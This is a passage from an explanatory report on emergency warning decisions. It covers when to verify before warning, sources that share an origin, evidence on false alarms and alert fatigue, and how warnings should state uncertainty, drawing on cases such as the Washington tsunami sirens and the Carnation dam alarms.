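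Focal News also spoke to Ashley Orrin of Hoquiam, who got her children up a hill in six minutes because she believed she had ten. Nutting (2026) explains in *When the Sirens Are Not a Test* that a tsunami from the Cascadia fault, just off Washington's coast, could arrive in 10 to 20 minutes, while one from Alaska would take at least three and a half hours. People on the coast would feel a Cascadia earthquake but not an Alaskan one, so they could tell the two apart. Even so, Nutting advises anyone in a hazard zone who hears the emergency tone to move to high ground first and confirm the alert on the way. The state therefore made people rush as they would for a local tsunami, when the earthquake was thousands of miles away.

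OPB describes state modeling of a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island, Alaska, in which La Push, Long Beach, Westport and Neah Bay would all have more than three hours before the first waves. This is good evidence that half an hour of checking usually does little harm when the earthquake is in Alaska. But it doesn't show what the staff knew that night, because the modeled earthquake was in a different place and would release roughly 500 times as much energy as the real one, and nobody has reported that the staff consulted the study. The Washington Military Department, the division's parent agency, also tells the public in a leaflet that distant tsunamis take more than three hours to arrive, but the staff on duty may not have remembered it.

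The staff could have worked out from the first message that there was time. It listed when a wave would reach three places in Alaska. A wave would reach Adak, 270 miles from the earthquake, in about an hour and Saint Paul in two and a half. Washington is roughly 2,500 miles away, so any wave would take several hours to get there. At 7:14, the staff could not have known that the center would finish its evaluation in 29 minutes, or that the result would be an all-clear.

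The delay would also have done more harm in some towns than in others. If the roads out of Ocean Shores jam as badly in a real evacuation, the town might need most of those hours to empty, so D would not be close to zero there.

If staff thought the warning covered Washington, they probably believed a tsunami was very likely. At a probability of 95 percent, the inequality favors sounding the sirens immediately over first making a 99 percent reliable check, even if the delay does no harm (a gain of 0.05 against a loss of 0.19). The staff may therefore have acted reasonably given what they believed, and it would be wrong to describe the mistake as a decision to skip a check to save time.

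They needed to reread the list of areas instead, which takes less than a minute and almost never goes wrong. If this check failed to confirm a real warning only once in a thousand times, the loss from checking would fall to about 0.02, and the check would be worth making even at 95 percent. Software could do it instantly by comparing the areas in the bulletin with the locations of the sirens and, if they did not match, asking the operator to confirm. A language model could do the same for a bulletin in ordinary prose, though a simple program would be more dependable for a list of place codes.

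The Washington Emergency Management Division had already found the weakness in its *United States Tsunami Alerting Analysis* (2026), a study it led for ten coastal states and territories. The study lists Washington among those with critical gaps in training duty officers to connect the technical language of bulletins with the right response. It also recommends that the warning centers clarify or stop using the phrase "still being evaluated", which confuses officials and the public. The agency has promised to review the siren error, and nobody has yet shown that this phrase misled the staff.

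The centers would be just as uncertain without the phrase. According to the analysis, the alerts for the 2022 Tonga and 2025 Kamchatka tsunamis began with similar wording, and the centers later raised them to advisories or warnings. An official who learned to ignore such messages would eventually ignore one about a real tsunami.

Tsunami forecasters have a formal alert level for this situation, the tsunami watch, which tells people to get ready while the evaluation continues. The center issues a watch instead of a vaguer statement if the magnitude is at least 7.9 and the waves are between two and six hours away. The November earthquake was too small for a watch. A watch can also lead people to do more than it asks. After an earlier magnitude 7.9 earthquake off Alaska, a county emergency director told Northwest News Network that some people evacuated because of a watch that only asked them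 to pay attention and wait for instructions.

When the earthquake is close, there may be no time for another check. On 5 December 2024, after an earthquake off Cape Mendocino in northern California, about 8 million people received a tsunami warning, many of them far from the hazard zone. In its analysis, the Washington Emergency Management Division blames the needless evacuations for severe congestion and several injuries. If a large wave had formed, though, waiting for better data could have killed people on the nearest beaches. The Division recommends sending phone alerts only to the mapped hazard zones instead of whole counties. That would reduce the harm from a false alarm without delaying the warning.

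### When to stop checking

One check often leaves some doubt, and the authority must then choose again whether to warn, stand down or check once more. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a general theory of this choice for testing munitions during the Second World War and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). An inspector who tests a fixed number of shells from every batch wastes shells whenever the first few results are enough to accept or reject the batch. Wald's method lets the inspector stop at that point.

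For each new observation, the tester asks how many times more likely it would be if the danger were real than if it were not. The tester multiplies these ratios together and stops when the product crosses one of two limits:

- Warn when the product reaches (1 − β)/α.
- Stand down when the product falls to β/(1 − α).

Here α is the acceptable false alarm rate, and β is the acceptable probability of standing down when the danger is real. The tester keeps gathering evidence while the result is between the two limits.

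A river gauge might read high 80 percent of the time when a flood is coming and 20 percent of the time when it is not. Each high reading then multiplies the likelihood ratio for a flood by 4, and each normal reading divides it by 4. If the authority accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 1 percent chance of missing a flood, it should warn when the ratio reaches about 20 and stand down when it falls to about 1/95. It reaches the warning threshold after three more high readings than normal ones (a ratio of 64). Because it is less willing to accept a miss than a false alarm, it needs four more normal readings than high ones to stand down (1/256).

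Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The proof assumes that each observation is independent of the others, and the test has no deadline. A flood does have one, and the authority should become less willing to continue as it gets closer. The inequality, together with the matching comparison between checking and silence, gives the range of probabilities in which one last check is the best choice. With the same 99 percent check and the same costs as before, the range shrinks like this:

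| Loss from warning late (D) | Stand down below | Check between | Warn above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | 0.05% and 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.06% and 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% and 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 19 | 1% | 1% and 5% | 5% |

As D approaches 20, a late warning becomes as bad as no warning, and the range narrows toward the ordinary warning threshold of 4.8 percent. The lower limits are so small partly because the calculation leaves out the effort of checking. They should be higher if the check occupies the only person on duty.

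A check planned for five minutes may take twenty. The person who was going to look at the river does not answer the phone, somebody suggests trying the sheriff, and nobody notices that D has gone from 2 to 10. An authority can guard against this by deciding, before the check begins, when it will stop waiting and what it will do then. If the probability is already above the warning threshold, the authority should warn when the time runs out. An AI system that monitors the emergency could track the deadline and remind the people in charge that they still have no result from the last check. Meanwhile, the authority can tell the public that it is still checking. When an earthquake alert has only seconds to reach people, there is no time for any of these steps.

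### Reports that share a source

Wald's method of multiplying the evidence from each report works only if the reports are independent. Suppose the chance of a fire in a certain street is 1 percent, and a report of a fire is ten times as likely if there is one than if there isn't. One report raises the probability to about 9 percent, and three independent reports raise it to about 91 percent. If two of the three people are repeating what they heard from the first, the probability is still about 9 percent.

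On the night of the Washington sirens, the more than 900 calls to Grays Harbor County were reactions to the sirens, so they were not evidence of a tsunami. A program that counted mentions of a tsunami on social media would have detected a surge from the whole coast and might have flagged it as a sign that something was happening there. Officials in Pacific County looked for details and found none. "There was never a threat, so there was no information to gather", the county wrote afterward.

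Official messages can overlap as well. At 7:15, a minute after the first bulletin, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent an alert, *Tsunami Message Number 1* (2026), to other countries around the ocean. It listed the same magnitude, depth and coordinates the national center had just published, and the national center soon revised all three. Anyone who thought the second message confirmed the earthquake's size was probably counting one preliminary analysis twice. The Pacific center did add a useful estimate that hazardous waves were possible within 300 kilometers of the earthquake. Washington, about 4,000 kilometers away, was outside that range, but the Pacific center told readers on the US west coast to rely only on the national center's messages.

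A reading from a separate instrument that measures something else is much better evidence. Earthquake sensors can only suggest that a tsunami may have formed, while buoy-linked pressure gauges on the deep seabed detect the wave itself. But according to the Washington Emergency Management Division's analysis, the network has 39 buoys, some of which are out of service for months, and a wave can take hours to reach the nearest one. When a volcano in Tonga caused a tsunami in 2022, the closest buoys were offline. The most independent check may therefore be the slowest, and whether it is worth waiting for depends on D.

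An AI system that gathers reports should try to trace each one back to whoever saw or measured the event, and count these original sources instead of the messages. This is hard with social media posts, which often omit where the information came from. The system's own checks can also share a source. Asking the same language model a question three times does not provide three independent confirmations, because all three answers depend on the same training and documents. Two different models are not independent either if both rely on the same mistaken news story.

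A second, independent source matters less when the first is very good. The caller from Camp Mystic who said the cabins were filling with water was describing what people there could see. An authority that waited for a second source before acting on that call would have gained little certainty and lost time the children needed. The absence of a second report is not always reassuring either, since a fire at 3 a.m. may have only one witness awake.

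### A legal duty to confirm first

Most warning laws let officials decide whether to check before they warn, but the Clery Act, a US law on campus crime, sets the order. Colleges in federal student aid programs must notify people on campus immediately once they confirm a significant emergency that threatens health or safety there. They may hold the message back if it would hinder efforts to help a victim or contain the emergency. The Department of Education's 2016 handbook on the act, since withdrawn, explained that an emergency is confirmed once an official has verified that it is real, even if many details are missing.

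Congress added this duty in 2008, after the 2007 shootings at Virginia Tech. A student killed two people in a dormitory at about 7:15 a.m. Police suspected a domestic dispute and thought the gunman had left campus. The university emailed students at 9:26, and about 15 minutes later the gunman began an attack in a classroom building that killed 30 more people. Officials had confirmed the first shooting within minutes but had not confirmed that anyone else was in danger, so a duty to warn "upon confirmation" would have helped only if they had understood it to cover a gunman still at large.

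In August 2025, colleges faced the opposite problem. On 21 August, hoax callers reported gunmen at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga and at Villanova University in Pennsylvania, where new students and their families were gathered for orientation. Both universities sent alerts, people hid or ran, and police found no gunman. Many more colleges received similar calls over the following days. At the University of South Carolina, callers reported a shooter in the library, with what sounded like gunfire in the background. A video then circulated of someone carrying what looked like a rifle but was an umbrella. To someone following on a phone, the video would have looked like a second source.

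A strict policy of confirming before warning would have prevented these false alarms, but the law does not require one. The law sets the latest point at which a college must send an alert, and a college that warns earlier based on a plausible call does not break it, so the colleges had to decide for themselves whether to wait for confirmation.

Shootings leave little time for another check. In April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed two people in an attack that lasted only a few minutes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an hour of hiding on a campus does 1 unit of harm, a miss does 100, and waiting for police to look inside the building loses half the value of the warning, so D is 50. The check is again 99 percent reliable.

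| Share of such calls that are real | Gain from checking | Loss from checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 0.99 | 0.25 | Check first |
| 1 in 50 | 0.97 | 1.01 | Nearly equal |
| 1 in 10 | 0.89 | 5.05 | Warn now |

A wave of hoaxes can therefore change the right response within a week, because the next call is less likely to be real. A college that hadn't heard about the calls elsewhere would reasonably have warned at once, while one that had heard about them had more reason to send an officer first, though neither could know what share of such calls were real.

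Faster checks would help more than a better estimate of that share. In a busy library, real gunfire would usually bring calls from several phones within a minute or two, and a dispatcher can ring the front desk. These signs are most useful before the college sends its alert, because afterward frightened students will report harmless noises such as slammed doors. Software could also compare a call with recordings of recent hoaxes, looking for the same voice, script or background noise, and give the dispatcher a result in seconds, which would keep D small. But if a miss is weighted at 100 and one call in ten is real, the college would do better to warn immediately than to rely on software that wrongly dismissed more than about 9 percent of genuine callers, even if its answer came instantly.

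## Whether false alarms and frequent alerts make people stop responding

The calculations so far assume that a false alarm today does not change how people respond to the next warning. Many emergency officials doubt this. They expect that people who have taken shelter after several false tornado warnings will not take shelter when a tornado is actually coming.

The worry that false alarms and frequent alerts make people stop responding combines three different problems. The false alarm effect, or cry wolf effect, is a weaker response to a warning because earlier ones proved false. Alert fatigue is a weaker response caused by the number of alerts, whether true or false. Opting out means turning alerts off, so later ones never arrive. A comparison of three hypothetical counties shows how a researcher could tell these problems apart.

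| County | Warnings in five years | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Birch | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Cedar | 30 | 15 | 50% |

If people in Birch respond less to the next warning than people in Ash, false alarms are the likely cause, because both counties had ten warnings. If people in Cedar respond less than people in Ash, the number of warnings is the likely cause, because half the warnings were false in both counties. Neither comparison would distinguish people who ignored the warning from people who had turned alerts off and never received it on their phones, so a researcher would also need data on phone settings.

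Definitions often mix the first two problems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on cybersecurity analysts, defines alert fatigue as leaving too many alerts uninvestigated or labeling too many harmless events as attacks. The two problems are also hard to separate in practice, because when an authority lowers its warning threshold, it sends more warnings and a larger share of them will be false.

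### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested in the laboratory whether false alarms make people doubt later warnings, and published the results in a 1984 book, *Cry Wolf*. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then canceled the threat, and each false alarm made the warnings less credible. This is evidence about whether people believe warnings, not whether they respond to them, and people sometimes take shelter from a danger they only half believe in.

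Later experiments measured what people do. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an unsalted road that froze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. A computer aid advised the volunteers, and the researchers varied how high the chance of freezing had to be before it recommended salting. False alarms made up 68 percent of its recommendations to salt when the threshold was 10 percent, and 53 percent when it was 40 percent.

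The volunteers followed the advice more closely when the threshold was 20 or 30 percent than when it was lower or higher. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no reliable difference to how well they complied or how good their decisions were. The false alarm ratio varied only between 53 and 68 percent, so the experiment could not show what happens when a system's warnings go from mostly right to mostly wrong.

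Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested a wider gap in false alarm rates on 2,000 people in the United Kingdom. In each of ten seasons, participants had 500 points, saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, and stated how much they would pay for protection. Unprotected players would lose all their points if extreme weather struck. One group received accurate forecasts, a second received forecasts that often exaggerated the danger, and a third received forecasts that often understated it. In the first nine seasons, about 25 percent of warnings were false in the accurate group and about 58 percent in the group with exaggerated forecasts.

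In the tenth season everyone received an accurate forecast. Among those who got a warning, the group used to accurate forecasts offered an average of 330 points for protection, and the group used to false alarms offered 305, about 8 percent less. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. False alarms in the first three seasons weakened the response about as much as recent ones, so the effect did not fade over the game. But the probability in the forecast affected people's offers much more than the history of false alarms did.

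The participants also had good reason to be skeptical, because the exaggerated forecasts gave a 60 to 85 percent chance of extreme weather when the true chance was sometimes as low as 15 percent. An authority that states the probability accurately but warns at a low threshold also sends many false alarms. Its false alarms might have a smaller effect, though this experiment did not test that.

Misses did not have the same effect. The group whose forecasts had understated the danger offered 349 points after a warning, more than the accurate group. These players also offered more without a warning (202 points against 170), presumably because they had learned not to trust a forecast that gave none.

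### What people do when the tornado is real

Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) analyzed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to hold other measured factors constant. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more. Simmons and Sutter also estimated that more false alarms and shorter lead times did about equal harm, and concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by moving its warning threshold in either direction.

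Casualty records do not show whether the victims ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues completed 804 telephone interviews with households in 17 counties between 2008 and 2010, each within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning. They compared what each person had done with the county's actual false alarm ratio over the previous three years.

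People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. According to the study's coefficients, a ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39 percent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

The respondents did not seem to know that their county had many false alarms. Asked how frequent they were on a scale from 1 to 10, 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. Their answers were not reliably related to the actual false alarm ratio once the researchers controlled for other factors. The answers also did not predict whether people had acted, although those who noticed the most false alarms should have responded least if noticing them makes people lose faith in warnings. Perhaps false alarms change people's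 habits without their keeping count, or perhaps counties with high ratios differ in some other way that the study did not measure.

The study interviewed 804 people, but everyone in a county has the same actual false alarm ratio, so it had at most 17 different values to compare. Only 11 percent of the households called took part, and 31 percent of respondents were over 65, compared with 13 percent of the local population. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

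Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no evidence that false alarms made people in the southeastern United States less likely to respond to tornado warnings. Their four online surveys in 2016 covered 4,162 people, including about 1,000 residents of mobile homes, who are especially vulnerable to tornadoes. On average, respondents guessed that 39 percent of tornado warnings in their area were false, but the actual average for their counties was about 88 percent. The actual percentage did not predict whether respondents said they had acted on a warning. Those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, possibly because people who take shelter are more likely to remember when no tornado came.

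Small sample size does not seem to explain why these surveys found no effect. Based on the published odds and p-values, a 10-point higher ratio could have lowered the odds of acting by at most about 3 percent in one pair of surveys and 6 percent in the other, with 95 percent confidence. That is much less than the 18 percent that the telephone interviews suggested.

However, the two studies measured different things. Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado, which did not have to be recent, and compared the answers with warnings from 2011 to 2016 in the respondent's present county. Some respondents may have misremembered what they did or lived somewhere else at the time, which would tend to hide a real effect. The other study had less of this problem because its interviewers called within a month.

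The death records have a different weakness, which is that areas with more false alarms may also have flimsier houses, so more people could die there even if everyone obeyed every warning. The Southeast, for example, has frequent weak, short-lived tornadoes, which are hard to warn of accurately, and many mobile homes, which offer little protection. Simmons and Sutter held several features of the tornadoes and warnings constant, but a regression can't adjust for every difference between Alabama and Kansas. As Hembach-Stunden and colleagues point out, where people live affects both the accuracy of their forecasts and many other things that influence their decisions. Their experiment avoided this problem by assigning people to forecasts, but the players stood to lose only five pounds.

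Some studies measure how people intend to respond to future warnings. A 2015 survey by Ripberger and colleagues, which Trainor and colleagues summarize, found that people who perceived more false alarms and misses tended to trust the weather service less, and that people with less trust tended to have weaker intentions to respond. But in the southeastern surveys, 58 percent said that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to and follow the next warning, while 38 percent said they would second-guess it.

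False alarms probably weaken people's response somewhat. The experiment that assigned people to forecasts found a small effect, and it has no obvious flaw that would produce one artificially. The field studies are too inconsistent to show that the effect is large for tornadoes.

### False alarms that people understand

The public considers some false alarms worse than others. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, such as when a funnel cloud never touches the ground. Another 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them said that forecasters had lied. About 7 percent thought of a siren test or malfunction, and 2 percent said there is no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

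A near miss, in which the danger almost arrives, should therefore damage trust less than a warning under a clear sky, because residents can see why the authority was worried. The weather service counts both as false alarms, so studies based on its false alarm ratios may combine warnings that damage trust with warnings that do not.

Mackie's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses*, from University College London's Warning Research Centre, states that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. This is plausible, but the note gives no figures to support it. In the telephone interviews, people who considered false alarms unjustified were no less likely to have acted than people who considered them reasonable mistakes. This is only indirect evidence, because they were asked what the term means and nobody had explained a particular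 false alarm to them.

Most people seem to forgive an ordinary false tornado warning. Respondents in the southeastern surveys said they felt more relief and gratitude after the warning than during it, and no more anger. False alarms about extraordinary dangers may divide people more sharply. In January 2018, an emergency agency in Hawaii mistakenly told residents that a ballistic missile was on its way and took 38 minutes to correct the message. In a later survey that Nautilus describes, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more ready to protect themselves next time.

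### The dam sirens in Carnation

Carnation, Washington, is a town of about 2,000 people downstream of a dam that supplies Seattle with water. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could reach the town. Carnation has a siren to warn of a dam failure, and residents grew up hearing it tested every Wednesday at noon.

On a Tuesday in July 2020, a crew working on the system accidentally set off the siren, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed and everyone should evacuate. The siren sounded for more than 40 minutes. Residents thought they had an hour at most. Cars filled the road west, and a horse trailer blocked a road to the east. Collienne Becker gave up trying to leave and went home, expecting to die. A passing driver told her he had seen a Facebook post calling it a false alarm, and a sheriff then confirmed that it was.

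The town had seven more false alarms by March 2024 and declared a state of emergency after the sixth. Becker told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she thinks waiting is probably the wrong decision. The mayor, Jim Ribail, said he drove to the evacuation site when the alarm sounded and nobody else came.

An empty evacuation site does not show how many people responded, so this may not be the false alarm effect it resembles. Many people tried to leave in 2020, and most of them drove in another direction. In later alarms, some may have stayed because they learned within minutes that the dam was intact. Nobody seems to have counted how many people set out each time, so the evidence for a decline is what a few residents say about themselves.

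Some residents also became more sensitive to the siren. Becker leaves town every Wednesday because she cannot bear the test. The director of the senior center said the alarms had left her organization better prepared to evacuate. Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher at the University of Delaware, told Nautilus that false alarms have made some communities less vigilant and others hypervigilant. An average over the whole town could show little change if some residents became less vigilant and others more so.

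Ignoring the siren could be a mistake even if every past alarm has been false. If the dam would fail once in 10,000 years (an invented figure) and there were two false alarms a year, roughly the rate in Carnation, about 1 alarm in 20,000 would be real. Someone who would drown by staying, and who values their life at the $10 million used earlier, would face an expected loss of $500 by ignoring the alarm. Most people value an hour spent waiting on a hill at less than that. A two-minute phone call to confirm the alarm might be better still, provided the caller would have time to get out if the line were busy.

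An accident during work on the equipment set off the July 2020 alarm. No official had judged that the dam was in danger, so a higher warning threshold would not have prevented it. The town also didn't get a better chance of detecting a real failure in exchange for the false alarm. Seattle installed a new system in October 2023, but residents complained that they could hardly hear it. The utility then upgraded the sirens, and the eighth false alarm came the following March.

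### Too many alerts

The strongest evidence of alert fatigue comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound an alarm whenever a patient's heartbeat, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. Many were silent messages on a screen, but audible alarms still averaged 187 per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 percent false.

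Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, filmed nurses at work. Nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when they had received more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. Most of the alarms needed no action, so the study could not separate the effect of frequent alarms from the effect of pointless ones. A busy nurse may also respond slowly because another patient needs help.

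The public receives far fewer alerts than hospital staff do. Counties in the southeastern surveys averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, fewer than the number of alarms one intensive-care bed produces in two hours. A nurse who ignores a monitor alarm can often see that the patient is fine, whereas a tornado warning concerns the listener's own family. The hospital results are therefore not a good estimate of how the public responds to its third flood warning of the year.

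Staff who receive too many automatic alerts can stop using them. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who had to check thousands of statistical alerts a day for signs of disease outbreaks or faulty data. They abandoned the alerts and looked through the data by hand, guided by intuition and the news. On days with few alerts, they could not tell whether all was well or the system was badly adjusted. An emergency office that connects an AI detector to its duty officer's phone could have the same problem.

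The surveys by Lim and colleagues are the most direct test of this among the public. They found that people in counties with more tornado warnings were slightly more likely to say they had taken protective action, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This is reassuring about a few warnings a year, but it isn't evidence about how people would respond to a phone that sounds every day.

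South Korea's COVID-19 text messages came closer to that. *Effects of COVID-19 Emergency Alert Text Messages on Practicing Preventive Behaviors* found that people who always read the texts and opened the links took precautions such as wearing masks about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as others. Men in their twenties were less likely to read them. But the link between reading and precautions may exist because careful people tend to do both. The survey also did not compare people who had received few texts with people who had received many, so it cannot show whether people tired of frequent texts.

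Opting out could do more harm than either kind of weakened response, because it also blocks alerts that the person would have obeyed. US authorities sent more than 84,000 Wireless Emergency Alerts in the system's first decade, and the threshold for sending one varies by agency. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings at the University at Albany, told Nautilus that someone annoyed by missing-person alerts might turn alerts off and then miss one for a deadly tornado. The agency that sent the missing-person alerts would never learn that they had contributed to the missed warning.

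If each unwanted alert led even 1 in 1,000 phone owners to turn alerts off for good, about 10 percent would no longer receive them after 100 alerts. This rate is hypothetical. A survey of people who received a warning could not measure the real rate, because it would exclude those who had opted out.

Authorities can reduce unwanted alerts without warning of fewer dangers by alerting smaller areas. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, when each warning covered a whole county. The weather service began drawing warning areas around the storm in 2007, and the study projected that this would shrink the warned area by 70 to 75 percent. Phone alerts have also become more precise. According to *AWARE* (2025), a study of emergency warning software, US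 rules now allow an alert to overshoot its target area by at most about a tenth of a mile.

Countries may also differ in how many false alarms people will accept. *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan* reports that participants at a workshop in Japan thought authorities should send alerts even if they turn out to be a "swing and miss". A workshop is weaker evidence of public opinion than a survey, but people who expect some false alarms may be slower to conclude that alerts are useless.

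### Adding lost trust to the cost of a false alarm

If a false alarm makes people less likely to obey later warnings, the warning threshold should be higher to account for that harm. The telephone interviews give a rough idea of how large this effect is.

Suppose a county issues eight tornado warnings in three years, six of them false, and 60 percent of people act on a warning. One more false alarm would raise the share of false warnings from 75 to about 78 percent. If the link Trainor and colleagues found is causal, the share of people who act would fall from 60 to about 58.7 percent.

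As before, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20 if everyone would obey a warning, so the figures are 0.6 and 12 if 60 percent would. Over the next three years, the county expects two more real tornadoes with warnings and six more false alarms. Each percentage point of lost compliance adds 0.40 units of harm from lost protection (0.01 × 2 × 20) and removes 0.06 units from needless sheltering (0.01 × 6 × 1), a net increase of 0.34.

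| Drop in compliance after one false alarm | Loss from lower compliance | Total cost of the false alarm | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.60 | 4.8% |
| 1.3 points | 0.44 | 1.04 | 8% |
| 5 points | 1.70 | 2.30 | 16% |
| 10 points | 3.40 | 4.00 | 25% |

The threshold rises from 4.8 to 8 percent with the drop implied by the interviews, but it would barely change with the results from the southeastern surveys. The table leaves out the effect of a correct warning, which should restore some trust. Including that effect would lower the 8 percent to about 7.

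An authority could use the same calculation to test whether its threshold for issuing warnings is too high. With the costs in this example, a single false alarm would have to lower compliance by about 51 percentage points for three years to justify the 60 percent threshold that the British weather service once used. No study of tornado warnings has found a drop close to that large.

When a false alarm makes people less likely to comply with later warnings, the harm depends on how often real danger comes. If a county expects ten real events in the next three years instead of two, each percentage point of lost compliance reduces protection by five times as much, so a place with frequent disasters has more reason to protect its credibility. In a town whose dam will probably never fail, lost compliance adds little to the expected harm from a false alarm, which is mostly fright and traffic.

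### Whether AI drafting will lead to more alerts

The effort of writing an alert has probably discouraged some unnecessary messages. If a language model can draft an alert in seconds, officials may send some they would not have bothered to write before. Nobody seems to have measured whether offices that draft with AI send more alerts, so this is an inference from their incentives.

Recipients together spend more time reading an alert than the sender spends writing it. A message to 100,000 phones that takes 30 seconds to read uses more than 800 hours of other people's attention. Drafting is the only part of this burden that the sender would notice, so making it easier removes the sender's share without reducing the time recipients spend reading.

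The increase may be smaller, because an official usually needs a superior's approval to send an evacuation order and faces angry residents and reporters if it proves needless, however little time it took to write. The increase therefore seems more likely in messages that don't need high-level approval, such as advisories, reminders and social media updates.

AI could also reduce the number of alerts each person receives. An office with time to write only one message may send it to the whole county, while a model could write separate versions for the three neighborhoods at risk so that no one else is alerted. Whether offices use the saved time to target alerts depends on what they track. Software that showed the sender how many alerts each neighborhood had received that month, and how many had proved false, would at least let the sender see the burden on residents before sending another.

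Detection systems run continuously and can watch for many hazards at once, so they could add far more alerts than drafting tools. Chatbots also cause needless alarm, which *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) measured in 32 test cases with no active official alert. A resident who gets warnings from a county, a news app and a chatbot on the same evening may not remember which of them sent a false one, and the county could lose trust because of another source's mistake.

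## How a warning should state what is not known

An authority that warns at a 5 percent threshold, or while a check is still under way, has to write about a danger that may well not exist. It must get people to act, but it should not claim more than it knows.

### What a warning must contain

In *The Warning Lexicon*, Sutton, Olson and Waugh (2023) compiled ready-made phrases for people who write Wireless Emergency Alerts. They organized the phrases around five items that Mileti and Sorensen's research links to prompt protective action. The sender should identify itself, name the hazard and its consequences, give the location, tell people what to do, and give a time, such as when to act or when the message expires. The items should come in that order in a 360-character alert, but in shorter messages the time comes before the instruction.

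Starting a warning with a familiar agency's name makes people more likely to understand and believe it. The ammonia alert that Snair and colleagues use as a bad example opens with "RCEMA", which few residents would recognize.

To build the lexicon, the team took 470 English-language message templates from eight American metropolitan areas, broke them into parts and merged the duplicates. This left 112 instructions for 48 hazards, ranging from avalanches to hostage takings. Few of the templates described what the hazard would do to people, so the team wrote 93 such statements using the websites of federal agencies and the Red Cross. Fifteen hazard experts then checked the facts and five communication specialists checked the wording. They deleted "stay away from sick people" because it could stigmatize some groups and because people often can't tell who is sick. For blizzards, poor air quality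 and several other hazards, some experts worried about how emergency offices would use the phrases, so the team checked that wording against published guidance instead.

*The Warning Lexicon* drew much less on the public than on experts. When it was published, the team had run one experiment on ordinary people, covering five of the 48 hazards. Messages with the lexicon's wording were easier to understand and believe than similar complete messages, and made people more confident that they could follow the advice. The team had not tested the lexicon's accompanying example messages, some of which may run over 360 characters.

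Most research of this kind measures what people think of a message, because asking what they would do in an imaginary emergency tends to exaggerate how many would act. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment during real weather events, in which warnings that described likely impacts changed behavior no more than those that described only the weather. People responded more when the event was closer in time. If space is short, a sender should probably cut the description of consequences before cutting the instruction.

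### Doubt about the danger, the place, the time and the response

The research behind the lexicon also advises senders to sound certain. A sender can do this and still be honest about an unconfirmed danger, because it can be sure of some things and unsure of others. It may not know whether there is a danger, where it is, when it will arrive or what people should do. "The situation is uncertain" could refer to any of these, so the message has to say which are unknown.

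If the sender does not know whether the danger is real, it can call the danger "possible" and give the evidence, such as callers' reports of a smell. If it does not know where the danger is, it should name the whole area the danger could plausibly reach. On the night of the Eaton Fire, commanders had lost much of their view of the flames. They could have told residents that the fire might spread west of Lake Avenue, even though the last clear reports had it moving east. If a flood could arrive between 2 and 5 a.m., people need to hear the earlier time, because someone who hears "2 to 5" may plan to leave at 4.

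Uncertainty about what people should do is harder to communicate, since the public usually knows less than the sender. A message that offers both sheltering and evacuating leaves each family to make a decision that the experts could not make. The sender should recommend one action that makes sense under most of the plausible facts, and change the recommendation later if necessary.

An instruction to go inside and close the windows can be firm even when the danger is uncertain. Suppose half an hour indoors costs a household $10 in inconvenience, breathing a toxic gas would do $5,000 of harm, and closing the windows would prevent half of that harm. Going inside is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a release is above 0.4 percent, so the instruction should be the same at 20 percent as at 90 percent. Writing "consider going inside" would only delay people from doing what the sender already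 knows they should do.

Some of the lexicon's templates work this way. The avalanche template pairs the "potential" for an avalanche with an order to leave. The one for a dam that might fail includes instructions to avoid the area and be ready to evacuate. But for a chemical release, Sutton and colleagues provide only a statement that the release "has occurred". A county with two worried callers and no instrument reading would have to adapt that statement, and a language model that filled in the template as written would report an unconfirmed release as fact.

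### Giving the public a probability

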